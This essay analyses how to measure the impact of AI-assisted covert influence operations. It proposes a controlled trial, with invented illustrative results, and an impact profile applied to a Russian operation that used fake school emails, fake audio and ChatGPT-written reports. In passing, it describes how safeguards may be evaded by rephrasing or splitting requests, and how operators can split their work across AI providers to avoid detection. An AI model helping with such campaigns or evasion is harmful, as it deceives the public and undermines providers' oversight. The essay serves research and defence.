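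A better trial would use real people on a closed platform, with a harmless subject. Researchers could recruit 5,000 volunteers and randomly divide them into 50 communities of 100. Each community would use a working copy of a social media site for a month and then vote on which of two similar charities should receive a real donation. The researchers would tell the volunteers at the start that some accounts might be deceptive, and afterwards which ones were.

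In 40 of the communities, a small team would secretly campaign for one of the charities. All the teams would have the same budget and deadline, and the researchers would randomly assign them to one of four conditions. The other ten communities would have no campaign.

- Without AI. The team does everything by hand.
- Text only. The team can use a freely available model to write posts, but people run the accounts.
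- Agent with safeguards. The team uses the new model as the developer would release it.
- Agent without safeguards. The team uses a helpful-only version, under the developer's supervision.

Comparing the text-only teams with those without AI would show how much operators gain from better and faster writing. Comparing the text-only teams with those that have an unrestricted agent would show how much the agent adds to what operators can already get free. The gap between the two agent conditions would show how much the safeguards prevent when people can rephrase a request or split it into parts. Anthropic's near-zero scores can't show that, because the model refused the whole campaign at the start.

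Moderators who didn't know which teams had AI would look for fake accounts and remove them. The researchers would record the number of posts, the accounts that survived, the volunteers who saw a campaign post, their opinions before and after, their votes, and the hours that both teams and moderators spent. They would survey the volunteers again a month later. In an invented set of results, the averages might look like this:

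| | Without AI | Text only | Agent without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts published | 300 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Accounts still open at the end | 5 | 5 | 40 |
| Volunteers who saw a campaign post, out of 100 | 30 | 32 | 70 |
| Change in opinion compared with no campaign, on a 100-point scale | 1 | 1 | 6 |

Teams with the text model published ten times as many posts as teams without AI but changed opinions no more, so a test that counted posts would overstate the model's effect. The agent published no more than the text-only teams, but it had a larger effect because its accounts survived and more people saw them. If the agent's extra accounts had reached no more volunteers than the others did, the trial would have supported the view that distribution is still the obstacle.

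Such a result means little unless the teams have to compete for attention. The researchers should fill the site with other things to read and pay volunteers for completing the surveys, not for visiting the site. Otherwise every team would start with a captive audience, which real operators don't have.

The trial would need many communities because people in the same one influence each other. If the average opinion typically varies by 4 points from one community to another, the number needed in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference is roughly

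n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 5² ≈ 10

Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 250 communities in each condition, or 125,000 volunteers across all five conditions. A trial of affordable size could therefore detect a large uplift but would miss a small one that might still decide a close election. People also care less about the choice between two charities than about politics, so their opinions would probably change more than in a real campaign. The comparison between teams should be more reliable than the estimate of any one team's effect.

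## What should an assessment of a real operation report?

In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian operation called Dark Clark a 5 on the Breakout Scale, its first rating at that level. That rating doesn't show how many people saw the operation's stories, whether anyone's opinion changed or how much ChatGPT helped. A fuller assessment would answer those questions separately, with a level of confidence for each. Researchers have proposed several ways to evaluate more than how far an operation spreads, and an assessment can draw on all of them.

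### Proposals that go beyond spread

EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators*, written for the EU-funded project vera.ai, compares six frameworks, including the Breakout Scale. It distinguishes effective impact, meaning changes in what people think or do, from potential impact, which analysts infer from views, shares and spread between platforms. Most of the frameworks do not clearly separate the two. Only the Breakout Scale and EU DisinfoLab's own Impact-Risk Index include detailed, practical instructions for scoring a case.

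The Impact-Risk Index rates a single hoax rather than a whole operation. An analyst enters how many views and reactions the hoax got, which languages and formats it appeared in, whether mainstream media or public figures repeated it, and whether it called for action or had effects offline. The latest version also covers AI personas and AI-written replies meant to increase engagement. Most of this information is public and the online calculator is free, so analysts can check one another's scores. But a hoax can appear in six languages without convincing anyone. EU DisinfoLab admits that existing frameworks treat psychological effects only briefly, and its comparison doesn't test whether hoaxes with higher scores change more opinions.

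*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is about operations that don't need to go viral. It adds three things to assess: people's individual conversations with AI, how far fake personas have become part of a community, and information in AI models. Outsiders would struggle to get data on the first two. Private conversations are visible only to the people in them and the companies that carry them, and judging a persona's standing could take months of group messages. Anyone can check the third by questioning a chatbot, although the tests of the Pravda network showed how much the answers depend on the questions.

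The paper applies its framework to cases that the Breakout Scale handles badly, and reports that the framework measures their impact accurately. Case studies can show that a framework accounts for facts the scale leaves out, but to show that it is accurate, researchers would need cases whose true effect they already knew.

The strictest standard comes from *Maps Without Destinations* (Langlois-Berthelot and Janin, 2026), a paper from the French think tank SKEMA Publika. It argues that visibility is only an intermediate variable. Views and shares matter if they help to estimate what people did differently because of the operation. The paper warns against assuming that exposure has an effect, citing a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments in American general elections that put the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on candidate choice close to zero. It also points out that a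 story few people see can matter if it reaches someone already close to acting.

Researchers have often applied this standard in controlled experiments, but an investigator who has just found a covert operation rarely has a control group. Waiting for one would delay a warning that platforms and editors need immediately.

### A profile in place of a score

Investigators can publish what they know early and leave room for better evidence later by using a profile with these entries:

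- Probable aim. What the sponsor seems to have wanted, and the evidence for it.
- Authentic audience. How many real people in the target group saw the content, including in private messages and chatbot answers.
- Belief and behaviour. What people thought or did differently, compared with what would have happened anyway.
- Attention. Whether people discussed a subject more or less than a forecast would suggest, or had more trouble finding it.
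- Costs imposed. The hours and money that institutions spent on a response, compared with what they had available.
- Institutional response. Fact-checks, denials, bans and policy changes, with any good they did. A prompt correction may limit the damage.
- Uplift from AI. What the operators achieved with AI beyond what they would have achieved without it.

Each entry also needs a confidence level that reflects the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect, since an investigator can be very confident that an effect was small. An entry that reports no evidence of an effect should state whether anyone looked for one, so that readers can distinguish a survey of 2,000 people that found no change from the absence of any survey.

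### The research centre run by Mia Clark

Dark Clark is a good test of the profile because it combined several kinds of deception. Its operators worked from Russia and targeted countries across Latin America. Much of the activity seemed meant to damage Ukraine's reputation, and some seemed meant to influence politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

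The operation is named after Mia Clark, the invented head of the Social Research Center. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and the region's relations with India. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the operators used the Clark persona to hire, pay and direct local researchers. The researchers interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently unaware that their employers were Russian.

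OpenAI inferred that the operators controlled the centre because the internal reports they wrote with ChatGPT covered pay scales and hiring and firing decisions. It found more than 60 articles published through the centre, many with original research. By contrast, the International Burke Institute, the supposed think tank that OpenAI had exposed in August, had mostly published copied articles.

The centre's purpose is unclear, since sixty honest articles about India and Latin America do Ukraine no obvious harm. The operators may have wanted a respectable name to use later, or access to the experts the staff interviewed, but both are guesses. There is evidence of one effect, on the staff, who did work that some of them might have refused if they had known who was paying.

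### An order to the schools

The operators reported that in May 2026 they sent emails in the name of Lima's regional education authority, telling schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera led a movement for Ukrainian independence that sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. The operators told their superior that some schools had obeyed and sent back photographs.

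Parts of this account have independent support. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) found that the Peruvian outlet Extra had reported on one such event at a school. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. After one of the Polish articles appeared, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning entry to people who professed support for Bandera. But the number of schools that complied comes only from the operators.

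The Ukrainian news site BlackSeaNews (2026) adds that the emails announced an invented "National Day of Cultural and Linguistic Diversity", and that the hoax came to light only two months later, after Ukraine's embassy made enquiries and Peru's education ministry issued a warning. It also describes a similar hoax in Ecuador, where some schools swore loyalty to President Daniel Noboa and to Erik Prince, the former head of the American military company Blackwater. BlackSeaNews got these details from two other outlets, so an assessment should mark them as unconfirmed until someone checks with the ministries.

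The school in Lima is unlikely to have held an event featuring Bandera without the emails. The politician's reaction is harder to attribute to the hoax, because Poles already had strong feelings about Bandera and a far-right politician might have made the same proposal after a different story. A rating based on that reaction counts it in full whether or not the hoax caused it.

### Fake recordings and an official denial

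The operators also spread fake audio. During anti-government protests in Bolivia in May, a clip appeared to feature an employee of the state water company warning that the government was about to declare a state of emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The government denied this. Another clip made it seem that Ukraine's consul in Ecuador had insulted Ecuadorians. In March, the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media had debunked a claim in a TikTok video that Ecuador's government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine.

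Johnson treats the fact-checks and denials as signs of success, because officials tend to deny a story once it has become too big to ignore. That is plausible, but a government facing protests might deny a rumour about the water supply even if only a few hundred people had heard it. The denial may have calmed people who believed the clip or introduced the rumour to people who hadn't heard it. To find out, a researcher would need a survey or figures for sales of bottled water in La Paz before and after the denial.

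The two kinds of reaction also count differently on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo gives a 5 when a politician or celebrity amplifies a story, and a government's denial isn't amplification in that sense. NPR reports that OpenAI considered the Peruvian campaign its widest-reaching case because a political figure responded publicly. The rating of 5 therefore seems to depend on one politician in Poland, although the operation mainly targeted Latin America.

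### Taking credit for other people's work

OpenAI warned that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because the operators sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman gives two examples of claims that are hard to verify. The operators said they were behind a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and behind anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Both the story and the graffiti had earlier been connected to Politology, a network that grew out of Yevgeny Prigozhin's operations and that Russia's foreign intelligence service has reportedly taken over.

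The claims may be true if Dark Clark was part of Politology; otherwise, Dark Clark's operators were probably boasting about another group's work. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but that would make sense in either case, and OpenAI couldn't determine whether the same organisation was responsible.

BlackSeaNews reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to find real incidents that they could present as their own. Investigators therefore have to find out who was responsible for an event even after confirming that it took place, as with the graffiti, which was real but could have been painted by someone else.

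An AI company can sometimes check a user's claim of involvement by comparing dates. If a user asks ChatGPT on Monday for a script about the water supply, and a recording with the same wording appears on Wednesday, the user was very probably involved in making it. If the user first mentions the recording on Friday, in a report to a superior, the claim proves little, because anyone could have heard the recording by then. Publishing these dates would help readers judge whether the user planned the recording or only took credit for it.

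### Dark Clark's profile

With the operators' unsupported claims left out, the profile looks like this:

| Entry | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probable aim | Damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics in some countries | Medium, but low for the purpose of the research centre |
| Authentic audience | Schools and readers of the Peruvian and Polish press, with no count of people | High that it existed, but its size is unknown |
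| Belief and behaviour | At least one school event and a staff working for a concealed employer; no measurement of opinion | High for the event, medium for its cause |
| Attention | News stories and fact-checks, with no forecast for comparison | Low |
| Costs imposed | Time spent on fact-checks and denials, with no record of hours | High that there were some, but their size is unknown |
| Institutional response | Bolivian denial, fact-checks and a Polish politician's proposal | High that they happened |
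| Uplift from AI | Faster paperwork, translation, fake documents and audio scripts | Low |

The operation deceived real institutions and got at least one of them to act. Its main aim was probably to make people in Latin America think less of Ukraine, but whether it did is unknown.

A profile would have been just as useful for an earlier case. In February 2025 OpenAI gave a 4 to a Chinese operation that had planted long articles criticising the United States in Latin American media. (This rating came before those of October 2026, which Johnson's article suggests were OpenAI's first high ones.) OpenAI thought the operators might have paid to place some of the articles, and it couldn't establish how many people had engaged with them. A profile would have listed the audience as "unknown", which a reader can't tell from a 4.

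### How much did AI contribute?

Dark Clark's operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create material for the campaign. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online.

OpenAI also compared the research centre to a fake independent news outlet linked to the Internet Research Agency in 2020, so Russian operators could run elaborate fronts before ChatGPT existed. OpenAI judged that Dark Clark and the Iranian operation Bogus Bylines worked much like elaborate operations did before generative AI, except that AI sped up some tasks.

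AI may even have done Dark Clark more harm than good. Suppose five operators each saved four hours a week on reports. Together they would have gained 20 hours, half of one person's working week, to spend on more hoaxes. But the reports also helped OpenAI discover the research centre, which had taken far more work to build. Darren Linvill of Clemson University told NPR that the operators were looking for a shortcut and that it helped get them caught.

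Linvill thinks AI did more for Bogus Bylines, because it helped the Iranian operators write articles that real outlets would publish, which would have been much harder a few years ago. If so, anyone who used the ratings to judge the danger from AI would wrongly rank Bogus Bylines, rated 4, below the operation rated 5.

Estimates of this kind are rough because they lack a baseline. Lai, Nimmo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 86 articles and reports about the harms of generative AI and found that only nine claimed to measure impact, all with surveys or one-off experiments. They argue that to measure what AI adds to influence operations, researchers would need to know what such operations produced before AI was available. They add that most existing work consists of separate case studies that nobody has put into a common form.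 Profiles that use the same entries every time could gradually provide a comparable record.

Lai and colleagues also point out that effects are easier to measure in a closed system with good records, such as a hospital or a court, than in society at large. The schools targeted by the hoax in Peru are close to such a system, because the education ministry could ask each one whether it received the email and what it did next. If 400 schools received it and eight held the event, the email worked on 2% of them. Nobody is likely to measure the hoax's effect on Peruvians' opinion of Ukraine as exactly.

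### If nobody knows the aim

Investigators often don't know what the sponsor wanted, and a profile that begins with a guess could mislead readers about everything that follows. But several entries, such as the number of people who saw a story and the hours a ministry spent on it, don't depend on the sponsor's aim.

Where the aim does matter, investigators can list the likely aims and judge the results against each. If Dark Clark's sponsor wanted to turn Latin Americans against Ukraine, there is no evidence yet that it succeeded. If the sponsor wanted to stir up trouble between Poles and Ukrainians, the politician's proposal was at least a small success. Investigators should write this list before looking at the results, and leave out the operators' wish to impress a superior.

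### Comparing one profile with another

A single number is easier to compare than seven entries, and a team with 30 cases and three investigators has to decide quickly which cases to investigate first. The Breakout Scale is still useful for that, so a profile can include the rating. Combining the entries into a new overall score would be a mistake, because the score would depend on how much weight each entry got.

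Suppose operation A scores 5 for audience and 1 for costs imposed, while operation B scores 2 and 5. If audience makes up three quarters of the total, A gets 4.0 and B gets 2.75. If costs make up three quarters, A gets 2.0 and B gets 4.25, so the ranking reverses even though the evidence is the same. An election office worried about its staff's time should compare the two entries for costs instead of the totals.

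Separate entries can also prevent circular comparisons. OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years, and finds that operations that get content into real media tend to reach further than those relying on fake social media accounts. This is probably true, but if OpenAI judges reach by the Breakout Scale, the finding partly follows from the scale's definition, because uncritical coverage in the mainstream media is enough for a 4. Counting real readers would test the finding properly.

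OpenAI has already partly adopted separate ratings. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave the articles in Bogus Bylines a 4 and the operation's social media comments a 2. These two ratings are more informative than a 4 for the whole operation.

### Companies that rate their own cases

OpenAI finds operations in its own records, decides which to publish, rates them and estimates how much its own product helped. Outsiders can't repeat this work because they don't have the prompts. The company also has an interest in both low and high ratings, since a low one suggests that its product did little harm and a high one makes its investigators' work look more important.

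The published ratings don't lean clearly in either direction. OpenAI gave its highest rating to an operation that used ChatGPT, and it lowered its rating of Stop News after outsiders found better evidence. It found no meaningful breakout in the Chinese campaigns of June 2026, even though one of them had apparently targeted OpenAI by claiming that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. OpenAI called that claim entirely false and may well be right, but an assessment shouldn't rely only on a company's word about its own security.

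The entry for uplift needs outside checks the most, because an AI company has an incentive to conclude that AI made little difference and sees only what operators do with its own models. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that an operation Anthropic had exposed was linked to the same actor as A2Z, an operation OpenAI had exposed earlier. OpenAI could make the connection because Anthropic had published the details. Investigators have also found invoices showing that Politology paid for both ChatGPT and Claude, according to Lautman, though they didn't establish a connection to Dark Clark.

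If a team wrote its hoaxes with another company's model and its reports with ChatGPT, OpenAI would see mostly the reports and might conclude that AI had played a minor part. Nobody has shown that Dark Clark worked this way, but OpenAI can't rule it out from its own records alone. The uplift entry should therefore name the models and tools that the investigator could observe, and companies that find the same operation should compare their records before they publish an estimate.

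Outsiders can already check published content. Antoniuk notes that OpenAI didn't name the outlets that ran the Bogus Bylines articles, but reporters found several of them, and NBC News counted at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors in the Middle East Monitor. OpenAI could have saved them the search by linking to the articles. To let outsiders check the prompts too, a company could give an independent team confidential access to a sample. The team would fill in the profile without seeing the company's version, and the company would publish both. If the company rated the uplift from AI "low" and the outside team rated it "high", readers would know that this entry was in doubt.
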